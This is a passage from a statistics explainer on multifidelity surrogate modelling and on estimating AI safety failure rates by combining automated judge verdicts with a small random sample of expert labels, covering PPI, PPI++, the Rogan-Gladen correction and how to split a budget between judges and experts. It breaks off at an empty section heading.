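This is why the choice of ρ matters so much. Fernández-Godino and colleagues note in their 2016 review that co-kriging selects the ρ that makes the discrepancy as simple as possible, even if that makes it larger. A later paper by Fernández-Godino, Park and colleagues, *Issues in Deciding Whether to Use Multifidelity Surrogates*, gives a similar example with three high-fidelity runs. A curve fitted to those runs alone had a typical error of 0.96. An additive correction to the low-fidelity function reduced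 the error to 0.19, and also allowing a scaling factor reduced it to zero.

For the function in the table, the co-kriging curve that Forrester and colleagues plot lies very close to the true one. Its standard error is nearly zero at all 11 low-fidelity points and less than about 0.1 between them, compared with more than 3 at x = 0.8 without the low-fidelity data. But the program estimated ρ from the four pairs as 1.87, not exactly 2. With that value, a straight line between the differences at 0.6 and 1 would predict about −4.1 at x = 0.8. The formula for the band treats the fitted ρ as exact, so it does not account for this kind of error.

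Both bands depend on assumptions that can't be fully checked with the data. The first model could not have predicted the dip from its four high-fidelity points. The second did well partly because Forrester and colleagues had built the low-fidelity function out of the high-fidelity one, a choice they call "somewhat contrived".

### Using the uncertainty to choose the next run

They also tried co-kriging on a more realistic problem, reducing the drag of an airliner wing with four design variables. The fast code took 0.6 seconds per wing and the slow one about two minutes. They started with 100 fast runs and 20 slow ones, then ran each new simulation where the expected improvement over the best wing so far was greatest. A design scores well under this rule if its predicted drag is low, or if the prediction is uncertain enough to leave a real chance that the drag is low.

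Over five searches, co-kriging on average found a slightly better wing than kriging and needed 79 successful high-fidelity runs instead of 119. The initial co-kriging model was only a little more accurate than the initial kriging model. Most of the benefit came later, because kriging's estimates were very uncertain in many places and its searches used high-fidelity runs to explore them.

The basic method assumes that repeating a run gives the same answer, which is true of most simulations, but a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Forrester and colleagues also describe a version for noisy results, in which the uncertainty does not fall to zero at a measured point and repeating a measurement can be worthwhile.

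### Error that more cheap runs cannot remove

The spread of a Gaussian process shows how well the runs cover the range of designs, but not whether the simulation matches the real world. In *Multifidelity Optimization using Statistical Surrogate Modeling for Non-Hierarchical Information Sources*, Lam, Allaire and Willcox therefore add a second variance for each simulation. An expert sets this variance, which can differ between regions of designs. The total uncertainty for that simulation can't fall below this amount, however many runs the engineer makes.

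They applied the idea to the lift of a standard airfoil, using a fast program called XFOIL and a slower solver for the Euler equations. XFOIL is reliable at low speeds and small angles, but not above about 65% of the speed of sound or an angle of 5 degrees. They had plenty of XFOIL runs at many of the faster and steeper conditions, so the Gaussian process alone gave a standard error of only about 0.001 for lift figures they didn't trust. The added variance widened the uncertainty band there. The combined model gave more weight to whichever program was less uncertain under each set of conditions.

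An automated judge may likewise be reliable on insults but poor on virology. The weakness of this solution is that somebody has to supply the extra variance. Lam and colleagues take it from expert opinion, so the final band is partly a judgement too. They also assume the two programs' errors are unrelated, which is doubtful for simulations that share simplifications.

### When cheap data make predictions worse

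Adding low-fidelity data can reduce accuracy. Toal's *Some Considerations Regarding the Use of Multi-fidelity Kriging* compares co-kriging with ordinary kriging using the same amount of computation, and gives an example from airfoil design. The high-fidelity result was a weighted average of drag at three speeds, and the low-fidelity result was the drag at one of them. Toal measured accuracy by r², the squared correlation between predicted and true values, where 1 is perfect.

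| Data | r² of the predictions |
|---|---|
| 150 expensive runs | 0.937 |
| 100 expensive runs and 250 cheap runs at 75% of the speed of sound | 0.957 |
| 100 expensive runs and 250 cheap runs at 20% of the speed of sound | 0.221 |

Drag at the higher speed closely followed the weighted average, but drag at the lower speed had almost no correlation with it. In principle, maximum likelihood could have set ρ to zero and ignored the poorly correlated data. Toal found that it often didn't do this on test functions, and that ρ could stay large even when the low-fidelity and high-fidelity functions had almost nothing in common. In some of these cases, adding low-fidelity runs improved the model's predictions of the low-fidelity function but worsened its predictions of the high-fidelity one.

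Toal's rules of thumb for using co-kriging are:

1. The r² between cheap and expensive results should be above 0.9.
2. Between 10% and 80% of the budget should go on cheap runs.
3. There should be more cheap runs than expensive ones.

The first rule concerns the pattern of the results rather than their size, because a low-fidelity function with large errors still worked well if it rose and fell with the high-fidelity one. The rule is also cautious. In a compressor study that Toal reviews, co-kriging improved the predictions considerably, even though the r² between low-fidelity and high-fidelity results was only about 0.85 for two of the three quantities.

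An engineer with ten expensive runs can't measure r² very accurately, and Toal calculated it from far more data than a designer would have. In *Characterising harmful data sources when constructing multi-fidelity surrogate models*, Andrés-Thió, Muñoz and Smith-Miles (2024) used 6,500 test problems to look for rules that need only the data at hand. They recommend using at least 2.5 times as many cheap runs as expensive ones, and ignoring the cheap data when there are 18 or more expensive runs per design variable. They also measure correlation within small regions, because a cheap simulation that is accurate only in some places can still help. Always using the same method gave a good model about 61% of the time. Using co-kriging only when r² was at least 0.7 raised this to 75%, and their full set of rules raised it to about 81%.

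Statistical checks on the fitted model don't reliably detect the problem either. Fernández-Godino and colleagues describe a turbine study with two design variables and two alternative low-fidelity simulations. The researchers combined 36 low-fidelity runs with between 4 and 12 high-fidelity ones, in 100 arrangements. Adding the better low-fidelity simulation improved the predictions in 59 arrangements, and adding the poorer one improved them in only 18. In the other 123 of the 200 cases, the engineer would have done better with the high-fidelity runs alone. Maximum likelihood identified 3 of those cases, and leave-one-out cross-validation identified 67.

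Cross-validation is worth doing, but passing it is weak evidence that the low-fidelity data improve the model. An engineer who can spare some high-fidelity runs should hold them back and use them only to test the finished model.

### Distance and simplicity

*A Novel Multi-fidelity Surrogate for Turbomachinery Design Optimization* (2026) still describes the Kennedy-O'Hagan formula as "a crucial assumption" of co-kriging. The formula is useful only if there is a meaningful distance between inputs and the discrepancy is simpler than the high-fidelity function. Distance matters because kriging assumes, as Toal puts it, that designs close together give similar results. *Multi-modal Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates with Conjugate Last-Layer Estimation* (2025) warns that co-kriging may do no better than a model of one source alone when the relationship between two sources is non-linear or discontinuous,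 although other methods can allow for jumps.

Wings meet the first condition easily, since an angle of 3.1 degrees is closer to 3 than to 8. Prompts have no obvious scale like this. A laboratory could count the words that differ, or have a language model turn each prompt into a list of numbers and measure the distance between lists. But "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a python?" have nearly identical wording and need different answers. A question and its Finnish translation share almost no words, yet they need the same answer. Rules such as 18 high-fidelity runs per design variable also can't be applied directly, because a prompt has no agreed number of variables.

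The discrepancy may not be simple, either. If an expert and an automated judge each mark a reply as safe or unsafe, the difference between their verdicts is zero where they agree and jumps to plus or minus one where they don't. Their disagreements might cluster by topic, in which case a laboratory could learn a lot from a few expert verdicts on each topic, or they might depend on details that no measure of distance between prompts captures. The laboratory can test this by checking whether the judge's errors on some prompts predict its errors on nearby ones. If it only wants an average failure rate over a known set of prompts, it doesn't need to run this test, because a control variate requires paired measurements but no measure of distance between prompts.

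## Can a small sample of expert verdicts correct an automated judge?

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 transcripts from an automated red-teaming run, and an automated judge flags 8% of them as unsafe. The laboratory wants to know what share an expert would flag, but can afford expert verdicts, or labels, on only 200. It picks the 200 at random and gets these results:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
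|---|---|---|---|
| Expert flags | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Expert passes | 10 | 180 | 190 |
| Total | 18 | 182 | 200 |

Only the grader differs here, so each of the 200 transcripts has two verdicts, one from the automated judge and one from an expert. The laboratory wants only an average, so it doesn't need to predict which of the judge's other 9,800 verdicts are wrong.

### The judge as a control variate

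The expert flags 10 of the 200 transcripts, or 5%. Without the judge, the laboratory would use that as its estimate, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 2% to 8%. The judge's figure of 8% has a random error of only 0.3 points, but its bias is unknown.

The judge flags 9% of the labelled transcripts but only 8% of the full set, so the sample probably contains slightly more unsafe replies than average, and the expert's 5% is probably a little high. The engineer in the earlier drag example used the same reasoning after ten flight conditions turned out to produce more drag than average. The general formula is:

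corrected rate = expert mean + w × (judge mean on all transcripts − judge mean on labelled transcripts)

The weight w sets how far the judge's results move the estimate. A weight of 0 leaves the expert's 5% unchanged. A weight of 1 gives 5% + (8% − 9%) = 4%. The laboratory would get the same 4% by subtracting 4 points from the judge's 8%, because the judge's rate on the labelled transcripts is 9% and the expert's is 5%. A weight of 1 is therefore equivalent to the engineers' additive correction with a constant discrepancy.

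Since 2023, statisticians have called this method prediction-powered inference (PPI), and the version with an adjustable weight PPI++. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) note in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* that PPI is closely related to control variates. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) report in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that Chaganty and colleagues had already proposed an essentially equivalent method in 2018, and found that it improved data efficiency by only about 10% with the automatic metrics of the time.

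### Choosing the weight

Full correction makes the estimate worse in this example, raising the standard error from 1.5 points to 1.7. This happens because the expert and the judge disagree on 12 of the 200 transcripts, which makes the average discrepancy harder to estimate than the expert's average verdict. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that full correction does not help if the judge's mean squared error is larger than the variance of the expert ratings. For yes-or-no verdicts, the mean squared error is the share of disagreements, which is 0.06 here, and the expert variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.

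A smaller weight fixes the problem. If the judge has marked far more transcripts than the expert, then:

variance ≈ (expert variance − 2w × covariance + w² × judge variance) / number of labels

The covariance measures how much more often the two flag the same transcript than they would by chance. Here it is 8/200 − 0.05 × 0.09 = 0.0355. The judge variance is 0.09 × 0.91 = 0.0819. The variance of the corrected rate is lowest when w equals the covariance divided by the judge variance, about 0.43. The corrected rate is then 5% − 0.43 × 1%, or about 4.6%, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points.

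Putting the best weight back into the formula leaves:

variance ≈ expert variance × (1 − ρ²) / number of labels

Here ρ is the correlation between the expert's verdicts and the judge's (not the scaling factor in co-kriging). In the example ρ² is 0.32, so using the judge removes nearly a third of the variance. The laboratory would need about 290 expert labels to get the same precision without the judge.

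The weight of 0.43 is the difference between two rates in the sample. The expert flags 8 of the 18 transcripts that the judge flags (44%) and 2 of the 182 that it passes (1.1%). A flag from this judge therefore raises the chance that a transcript is unsafe by 43 percentage points, whereas full correction counts it as a rise of 100. The laboratory could get the same estimate without the formula by applying the two rates to the full set. About 356 of the 800 flagged transcripts and about 101 of the 9,200 passed ones would be unsafe, for a total of 457 in 10,000, or 4.6%.

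In practice the laboratory has to estimate the weight from the same 200 labels, only ten of which are unsafe. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) stabilises PPI++ for small samples by pulling the weight towards a target and allowing for the weight's error. Arawjo's software gives no statistics for fewer than 15 labels. That minimum is low for safety work, because if 5% of transcripts are unsafe, a random sample of 15 will contain no unsafe ones 46% of the time. The formula will then return a weight of 0, a failure rate of 0 and a standard error of 0.

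### Random sampling instead of smoothness

The correction works because a random sample has, on average, the same share of judge flags as the full set. The term in brackets therefore averages zero, and any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. (Estimating the weight from the labels adds a small bias, which shrinks as the labels increase.)

This correction does not require the judge to make similar errors on similar transcripts. The judge could be right about a transcript on killing a Python process and wrong about one on killing a python, and the average discrepancy between its verdicts and the experts' would still be well defined.

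The sampling has to be random. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the choice of which transcripts to label depends on neither the expert's verdict nor the judge's. In the example, sending the expert only the flagged transcripts to save effort would find the 356 unsafe replies among them but miss the 101 that the judge passed, more than a fifth of all the unsafe replies. Letting experts pick the transcripts that look interesting causes a similar problem, and nobody could calculate its size.

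Some transcripts can have a higher chance than others of going to the expert, as long as the laboratory knows each chance. Angelopoulos and colleagues divide each discrepancy by the probability that the expert would see that transcript. If the expert reads one in four flagged transcripts and one in a hundred of the others, each discrepancy is multiplied by 4 if the transcript was flagged and by 100 if it was not.

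*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most uses of PPI in AI evaluation assume a sampling plan that does not depend on earlier results, although newer extensions relax this. The laboratory can meet this assumption even if its attack program adapts to the model's replies, because it can draw 200 of the 10,000 transcripts at random once they all exist. The estimate then applies to those 10,000 transcripts, not to what another program or a human tester would have found.

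The Stanford AIMS Lab recommends PPI for estimating the share of red-team attacks that a model resists, but demonstrates it only on simulated data.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from a test that makes mistakes. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction that uses the test's sensitivity and specificity. For an AI judge, sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe replies that it flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of truly safe replies that it passes, here 180 of 190, or 94.7%.

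The judge's flags are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the 10,000 transcripts, the formula gives 0.027 / 0.747, or about 3.7%. In an earlier example, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flagged 6.7% of replies when only 2% were unsafe, and the formula corrects that 6.7% to exactly 2%.

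The denominator is Youden's J, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. Dividing by J multiplies the numerator's variance by 1/J², so the standard error doubles when J is 0.5 and grows tenfold when J is 0.1. The formula can also produce an impossible failure rate. If the judge had flagged 5% of the full set instead of 8%, the estimate would have been slightly below zero.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, proposes checking J before trusting any corrected estimate. J can vary widely by subject. When Mistral Large graded answers from the small model Gemma 3 12B, J was 0.40 for mathematics questions but 0.09 for biology, where the margin of error included zero. PPI++ works better than Rogan-Gladen when J is low, but Fiedler advises treating all the estimates with more caution rather than just switching formulas.

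*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard error for the Rogan-Gladen correction that includes the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity. In the example, this standard error is 2.2 points, well above the 1.5 points from the expert labels alone. About nine-tenths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity. Because nearly all the transcripts are safe, a one-point error in the specificity moves the estimate by about 1.3 points.

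In return, the Rogan-Gladen correction protects against an unrepresentative set of labels. Suppose the laboratory already has expert labels on an old collection in which half the transcripts are unsafe, and the judge has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity on it. The judge flags 42.5% of the old collection, 7.5 points too few. Full correction would add 7.5 points to the new flag rate of 8%, giving 15.5%. Rogan-Gladen gives 4%, because it measures the judge separately on unsafe and safe transcripts, so the proportion of each in the old collection doesn't affect the result. In simulations, Lee and colleagues held the true rate in the test set at 50% and varied it in the labelled set from 25% to 75%. Of the corrections they compared, only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased.

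This protection works only if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both sets. If experts chose the cases in the old collection for their difficulty, the judge probably makes more mistakes on them than on ordinary transcripts, and the correction will be wrong.

### Comparing the estimators

For the 10,000 transcripts, the methods give:

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Expert labels needed for the same precision |
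|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels only | 5.0% | 1.5 points | 200 |
| Full correction (PPI) | 4.0% | 1.7 points | about 160 |
| Tuned weight (PPI++) | 4.6% | 1.3 points | about 290 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 3.7% | 2.2 points | about 100 |

The four estimates are compatible, since they differ by less than their standard errors. Their precision varies much more. With Rogan-Gladen, the laboratory would lose about as much precision as if it discarded half its expert labels.

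Chen and colleagues prove that this ranking holds beyond the example, for yes-or-no verdicts and large random samples. PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest variance that any standard estimator can achieve. Maximum likelihood, which finds the failure rate, sensitivity and specificity that best fit all the verdicts together, ties with it. PPI comes next and Rogan-Gladen last, unless the judge is perfect.

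They also ran simulations with 2,000 cases, 1% to 10% of which had human labels. PPI++ typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than PPI did. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were only 60%, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

Their real data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They took three pairings of Claude Opus 4 with another model, each with 414 to 494 votes, and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. In each trial they kept 10% of the human votes as labels and tried to recover the win rate from the rest. For some combinations of judge and pairing, the interval based on raw judge verdicts never contained the true win rate in 1,000 trials. Intervals from PPI++ contained it about as often as they should and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were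 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which makes them nearly useless, since a win rate can only lie between 0 and 1.

Even with PPI++, these judges, which had a J between 0.14 and 0.46, seem to have saved no labels. The usual formula gives an interval about 0.25 wide from 41 to 49 human votes alone.

Lee and colleagues examined whether the Rogan-Gladen correction would beat the same number of human labels used alone. They estimated the sensitivity and specificity of seven judges on Chatbot Arena data and found none accurate enough for the correction to do better, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

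Their condition is harder to meet when failures are uncommon. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and it can mark unlimited transcripts, both must be at least 85% when half the replies are unsafe, about 96% when 5% are, and about 99% when 1% are. PPI++ has no such threshold because, in large samples, the weight it gives the judge's verdicts falls towards zero if the judge is uninformative.

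### Why a judge rarely saves more than half the labels

Dorner and colleagues show that running the judge on more transcripts quickly stops making up for having few expert labels. For yes-or-no verdicts and randomly chosen labels, they prove that no unbiased method using only those verdicts can beat the tuned weight. The judge therefore multiplies the effective number of expert labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 1.48 in the example. Increasing the 10,000 transcripts to ten million would raise that effective number only from about 293 to 296.

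Their main result is that this factor cannot exceed two if the judge agrees with the expert at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model gives a good reply. The example meets this condition, because the judge agrees with the expert on 94% of the labelled transcripts and the expert passes 95% of them.

For a judge that does better than chance, the limit follows in a few steps:

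1. If agreement is no higher than the share of safe replies, the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model has failures.
2. The mistakes are misses plus false alarms, and the failures are misses plus correct flags. There must therefore be at least as many false alarms as correct flags. In the example there are 10 and 8.
3. At most half of the judge's flags are then correct, so a flag cannot raise the chance of an unsafe reply by more than 50 points. The tuned weight is at most 0.5.
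4. For yes-or-no verdicts, ρ² equals this weight multiplied by Youden's J (0.43 × 0.75 = 0.32 in the example). J is at most 1, so ρ² is at most 0.5, and 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.

For safety tests, this means the judge must be more accurate as the model gets safer. If a model fails on 1% of transcripts, the limit still applies to a judge that agrees with experts 98.9% of the time. According to Dorner and colleagues, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model has failures could multiply the effective number of expert labels by up to four. To replace nine-tenths of the expert labels, the judge could make at most one mistake for every five model failures. For the model that fails 1% of the time, the judge would have to agree with experts at least 99.8% of the time.

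The savings in their experiments were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the savings factor exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one, and it was often far below two. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers, the factor came close to two for some models when GPT-4 was the judge, but never reached it. Those judges are now old, but a laboratory that upgrades both the judge and the model under test may gain nothing, because the limit depends on how the two compare.

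A newer judge has not clearly done better at predicting human preferences. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with the human choice in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons. If the human choices split roughly evenly between the two answers, adding the judge's verdicts helps only about as much as collecting 16% more human labels.

Agreement with the expert is also a poor guide to how much a judge can reduce the need for expert verdicts. A judge might flag one reply in twenty at random when the model fails on one in twenty. The judge would then report the correct failure rate and agree with the expert about 90% of the time, but its verdicts would contain no information about which replies failed. Dorner and colleagues prove that such cases exist at any level of agreement between 50% and 100%.

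Researchers often report high agreement and then run ordinary statistics on the judge's scores. Arawjo found that for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". In one demonstration, a real judge with "substantial agreement" produced a result that looked highly significant but was false, even though the hypothetical researchers had combined several judges and checked them against two human raters. Arawjo suggests using ρ² instead, and considers a judge worthwhile at 0.4 or above and too poor to use below 0.2. The judge in the example has a ρ² of 0.32, which is between these thresholds.

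The savings factor can exceed two in some cases. If judging is much easier than the task, the judge may make far fewer mistakes than the model. That is plausible for spotting insults, but less so for deciding whether a virology protocol would work. The judge can also give a probability instead of a verdict. In the MMLU experiments, this improved the savings and raised the savings factor slightly above two for a model that was 5% less accurate than the judge, but not for models close to the judge or better. Splitting the transcripts into groups and correcting each separately can also help, although the factor rarely exceeded two for the strongest models tested.

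Another option is to accept some bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses maximum likelihood but restricts the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate to ranges estimated from the labels. In the example, 8 correct flags out of 10 would restrict the sensitivity to between roughly 60% and 88%. The restriction prevents implausible estimates when labels are scarce, but it introduces bias if the true sensitivity lies outside the range. The restriction reduced the mean squared error, which counts both bias and variance, by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all transcripts as one group. Grouping transcripts by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest with few labels, but they are still modest compared with the savings a laboratory might have hoped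 for.

### Why the judge's verdicts cannot reveal its own bias

Since expert labels are so expensive, it would be convenient to work out the judge's bias from its verdicts alone. The Rogan-Gladen equation shows why this fails. All of the following would make a judge flag 8% of transcripts on average:

| True failure rate | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | any | 92% |
| 4% | 80% | 95% |
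| 8% | 100% | 100% |
| 16% | 50% | 100% |

More transcripts would make the 8% more precise but would not help to choose between the rows, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. Adding more judges solves it only under extra assumptions, usually that the judges' errors are unrelated, which is doubtful for models trained on similar data.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for judges that compare pairs of answers. Such judges often favor longer or more elaborate answers, and a common remedy is to fit a statistical model with a quality score for each answer and a term for the judge's bias toward elaboration. But if a judge keeps choosing the elaborate answers, they may be better or the judge may be biased. The verdicts fit both explanations equally well, because raising the quality score of every elaborate answer and lowering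 the bias term by the same amount leaves every predicted verdict unchanged.

Researchers found that in 48 sets of real judge verdicts, every size of bias fitted the data equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Software that reports a "debiased" score has therefore relied on an assumption, usually that elaborate answers are no better on average than terse ones. The correction helped where that was roughly true, but where better answers also tended to be more elaborate, it removed real differences in quality and made the ranking worse.

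They suggest two ways to get the missing information. The first is to collect a few trusted labels and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with them. With at least ten labels, this check never wrongly approved a correction in 6,000 simulated decisions. Because those decisions were not all independent, they put the upper bound on its error rate at 6%. The second is to show the judge the same content in a terse version and an elaborate one. The quality is equal by design, so any preference must be bias. GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborate version every time.

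A laboratory could test a safety judge for a bias it already suspects without any experts, by comparing the judge's verdicts on paired versions of a reply. For instance, it could add a polite disclaimer to an unsafe reply and check whether the verdict changes. But it would still need experts to test whether the judge can recognise a dangerous protocol.

### When experts disagree

All these corrections treat the expert's verdict as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that either human graders do not disagree or a rule fixed in advance settles their disagreements. But experts do disagree, as the chemists who rated Mythos 5.1 did. In a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, which *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) summarises, GPT-4 agreed with human graders more than 80% of the time, about as often as two humans agreed with each other.

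The effect of expert disagreement depends on what the laboratory wants to estimate. Suppose it wants the average expert verdict, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen expert would flag a randomly chosen transcript. The control variate still gives an unbiased estimate if the laboratory assigns experts to transcripts at random. But disagreement limits how much the judge can help, because a judge whose only input is the transcript cannot predict which expert will read it. The squared correlation between judge and expert can be no higher than the correlation between two experts.

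That limit can be surprisingly low. Suppose each expert flags 5% of transcripts and any two experts agree on 95% of them. When one expert flags a transcript, another flags it only half the time, and the correlation between them is 0.47. Even a judge that perfectly predicted the experts' average opinion could multiply the effective number of labels by at most 1.9. Some of a real judge's apparent errors are therefore cases where a second expert would also have disagreed with the first.

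If the laboratory instead wants to know whether a reply is truly dangerous, random mistakes by experts cause bias as well as noise. For example, if 5% of a model's replies are dangerous and experts misjudge 2% of both dangerous and safe replies, they miss 0.1% of all replies and wrongly flag 1.9%, so their average is 6.8%. More labels from the same experts will only bring the estimate closer to 6.8%. To correct it, the laboratory would need to check some of the replies with a better method than a single expert's opinion, such as a panel discussion or a laboratory test. It could then treat the individual experts as the cheaper measurement.

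Taking a majority vote does not necessarily help, because it changes the quantity being estimated. A reply that one expert in three would flag counts as a third of a failure in the average verdict, but usually as no failure in a majority vote. Voting also uses several labels on each transcript, so the same number of labels covers fewer transcripts. With the level of disagreement above, the standard error of the average verdict is 1.5 points when one expert reads each of 200 transcripts, and 1.9 points when two experts read each of 100. A laboratory that only wants the average should therefore have most transcripts read once, with enough second readings to measure the disagreement.

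These standard errors also assume that each verdict comes from a different expert. If one strict virologist reads all 200 transcripts, the calculated standard error of 1.3 points leaves out the chance that a more lenient colleague would have flagged half as many.

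## How should a fixed budget be split between machines and experts?

In the last example, the laboratory already had 10,000 judged transcripts and 200 expert labels, and only had to combine them. A laboratory still planning its test can choose both numbers. It can buy many more judge verdicts for each expert label it gives up, and the best split depends on how cheap the judge is and how closely its verdicts follow the expert's.

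### The square-root rule

Engineers who want an average over many conditions use multifidelity Monte Carlo. This method takes the control-variate estimate and chooses the numbers of cheap and expensive runs that minimise its error for a given budget. For one cheap model, Peherstorfer and colleagues give the best ratio as:

cheap runs per expensive run = √[(expensive cost / cheap cost) × ρ² / (1 − ρ²)]

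Here ρ is again the correlation between the cheap and expensive results. The formula is easier to understand once the variance of the estimate is split into two parts. For a judge and an expert, with the best weight:

variance = expert variance × [(1 − ρ²) / expert labels + ρ² / judge verdicts]

The first part comes from differences between transcripts that the judge's verdicts do not track, and only more expert labels can reduce it. More judge verdicts reduce the second part. The factor ρ² / (1 − ρ²) compares the two parts. It equals 1 when ρ² is 0.5, 9 when ρ² is 0.9 and 99 when ρ² is 0.99. The cost ratio is the number of judge verdicts the laboratory could buy for the price of one expert label. The square root reflects diminishing returns, since each doubling of the judge verdicts costs twice as much as the last and removes half as much variance. If the judge becomes 100 times cheaper,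 the laboratory should buy only 10 times as many verdicts per label.

Suppose a judge verdict costs a thousandth as much as an expert label. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) uses $5 as an illustrative price for a human judgment, which would put the judge at half a cent, though a virologist would charge far more than $5. The judge in the example has a ρ² of 0.32, so the variance is lowest at about 22 verdicts per label, where it is 71% of what the same money would achieve if spent only on expert labels. The laboratory had 50 verdicts per label, but moving to the best ratio would reduce its standard error by less than 1%.

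A cheap model can also cost too much, relative to the expensive one, to be worth using. Almost any judge that costs a thousandth as much as the expert helps, because its ρ² only has to exceed about 0.004. A simulation that costs a tenth as much as the expensive one needs a ρ² above 0.33, and one that costs 40% as much needs a ρ² above 0.8.

*Multifidelity Monte Carlo for Efficient Estimation of Drag-Coefficient Statistics* (Boskovic, Pfeiffer and Beck, 2026) applies the method to satellites in very low orbits. The slowest simulation follows gas molecules and the collisions between them. A faster one leaves out the collisions and needs 12% to 40% as much computation, and another applies a formula to each panel of the satellite's surface and needs almost none. For the same total computation, the method reduced the error in the average drag by a median factor of between 1.5 and 3 in each of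 six cases. It was less reliable for estimating how much the drag varies, and in one case it produced some negative variances, which are impossible. Similarly, a budget split that suits estimating an average failure rate may be wrong for estimating another quantity, such as how much the failures vary in severity.

The formula extends to several cheap sources. Suppose the laboratory can also hire generalists at a twentieth of the expert's price, and their verdicts have a ρ² of 0.6 with the expert's. The best mix is then about 4 generalist verdicts and 28 judge verdicts for each expert label, and the variance falls from 71% to 59% of the expert-only figure. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose which automated predictors to consult for each item. Slack, Wang and colleagues report that a mix of automated tests, generalists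 and experts found new vulnerabilities more efficiently, but that is a different aim from estimating a rate.

### The best rate of expert labelling

Angelopoulos and colleagues solve the same problem for AI evaluation. The judge scores every transcript, and a random draw decides whether an expert reads it too. Each transcript then contributes:

judge score + (expert verdict − judge score) / chance of expert review

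The second term counts only if the expert read the transcript. Dividing each correction by the chance of review lets it also represent the transcripts nobody checked. The estimate is the average of these contributions.

If every transcript has the same chance p of expert review, the error and the cost are:

- mean squared error of the estimate = (expert variance − judge error + judge error / p) / transcripts
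- cost = transcripts × (p × expert cost + judge cost)

"Judge error" here is the judge's own mean squared error against the expert. A lower p lets the laboratory afford more transcripts, but it also magnifies the judge's errors. The best compromise is:

p = √[(judge cost / expert cost) × judge error / (expert variance − judge error)]

If the judge error equals or nearly equals the expert variance, experts should read everything. The table shows what it takes to match the precision of 200 expert labels when the expert variance is 0.0475 and the judge costs a thousandth as much as an expert.

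| Judge error | Experts read | Transcripts | Expert labels | Cost compared with experts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | all | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| 0.032 | 1 in 22 | about 3,000 | 138 | 71% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 61 | about 2,700 | 45 | 24% |

The judge in the running example has an error of 0.06, so the laboratory would discard it under this rule but use it under the square-root rule. The rules disagree because this one gives the judge's raw verdicts a weight of 1. The laboratory can resolve the disagreement by calibrating the judge first, replacing each flag with 0.44 and each pass with 0.011, the shares of flagged and passed transcripts that an expert would flag. That lowers the judge's error to 0.032, and both rules then give one expert label for every 22 judge verdicts. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrate their judges in a similar way and also tune the weight after sampling.

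### Sending more of the doubtful cases to experts

The laboratory can do better if it knows where the judge is likely to be wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that each item's optimal chance of expert review is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it. The chance cannot exceed 1, so experts review every item whose expected error is above a certain level.

Suppose the judge with an average error of 0.01 is wrong on 0.25% of routine transcripts, which make up four-fifths of the total, and on 4% of technical ones. It is 16 times as likely to be wrong about a technical transcript, so experts should read technical transcripts at four times the rate, about 1 in 31 technical transcripts and 1 in 122 routine ones. This lowers the cost from 24% to 16% of the expert-only cost.

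If the laboratory swapped the two groups, the cost would rise to 65%. This can easily happen if the laboratory relies on the judge's own confidence. A judge that gives a probability g of an unsafe reply has an expected squared error of g × (1 − g), but only if its probabilities are accurate. If the judge is overconfident, some of its worst mistakes get low review rates. When an expert reads one of them, the correction counts hundreds of times and the estimate jumps.

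Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, demonstrated the problem on survey data about a presidential candidate's approval. They trained the predictive model on little data so that its uncertainty scores would be poor. Choosing whom to survey by these scores gave less precise results than choosing at random. They propose mixing the score-based sampling rates with equal rates, moving closer to equal rates when the scores look unreliable. In large samples, the best mixture is at least as precise as either method alone.

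### Tests on real data

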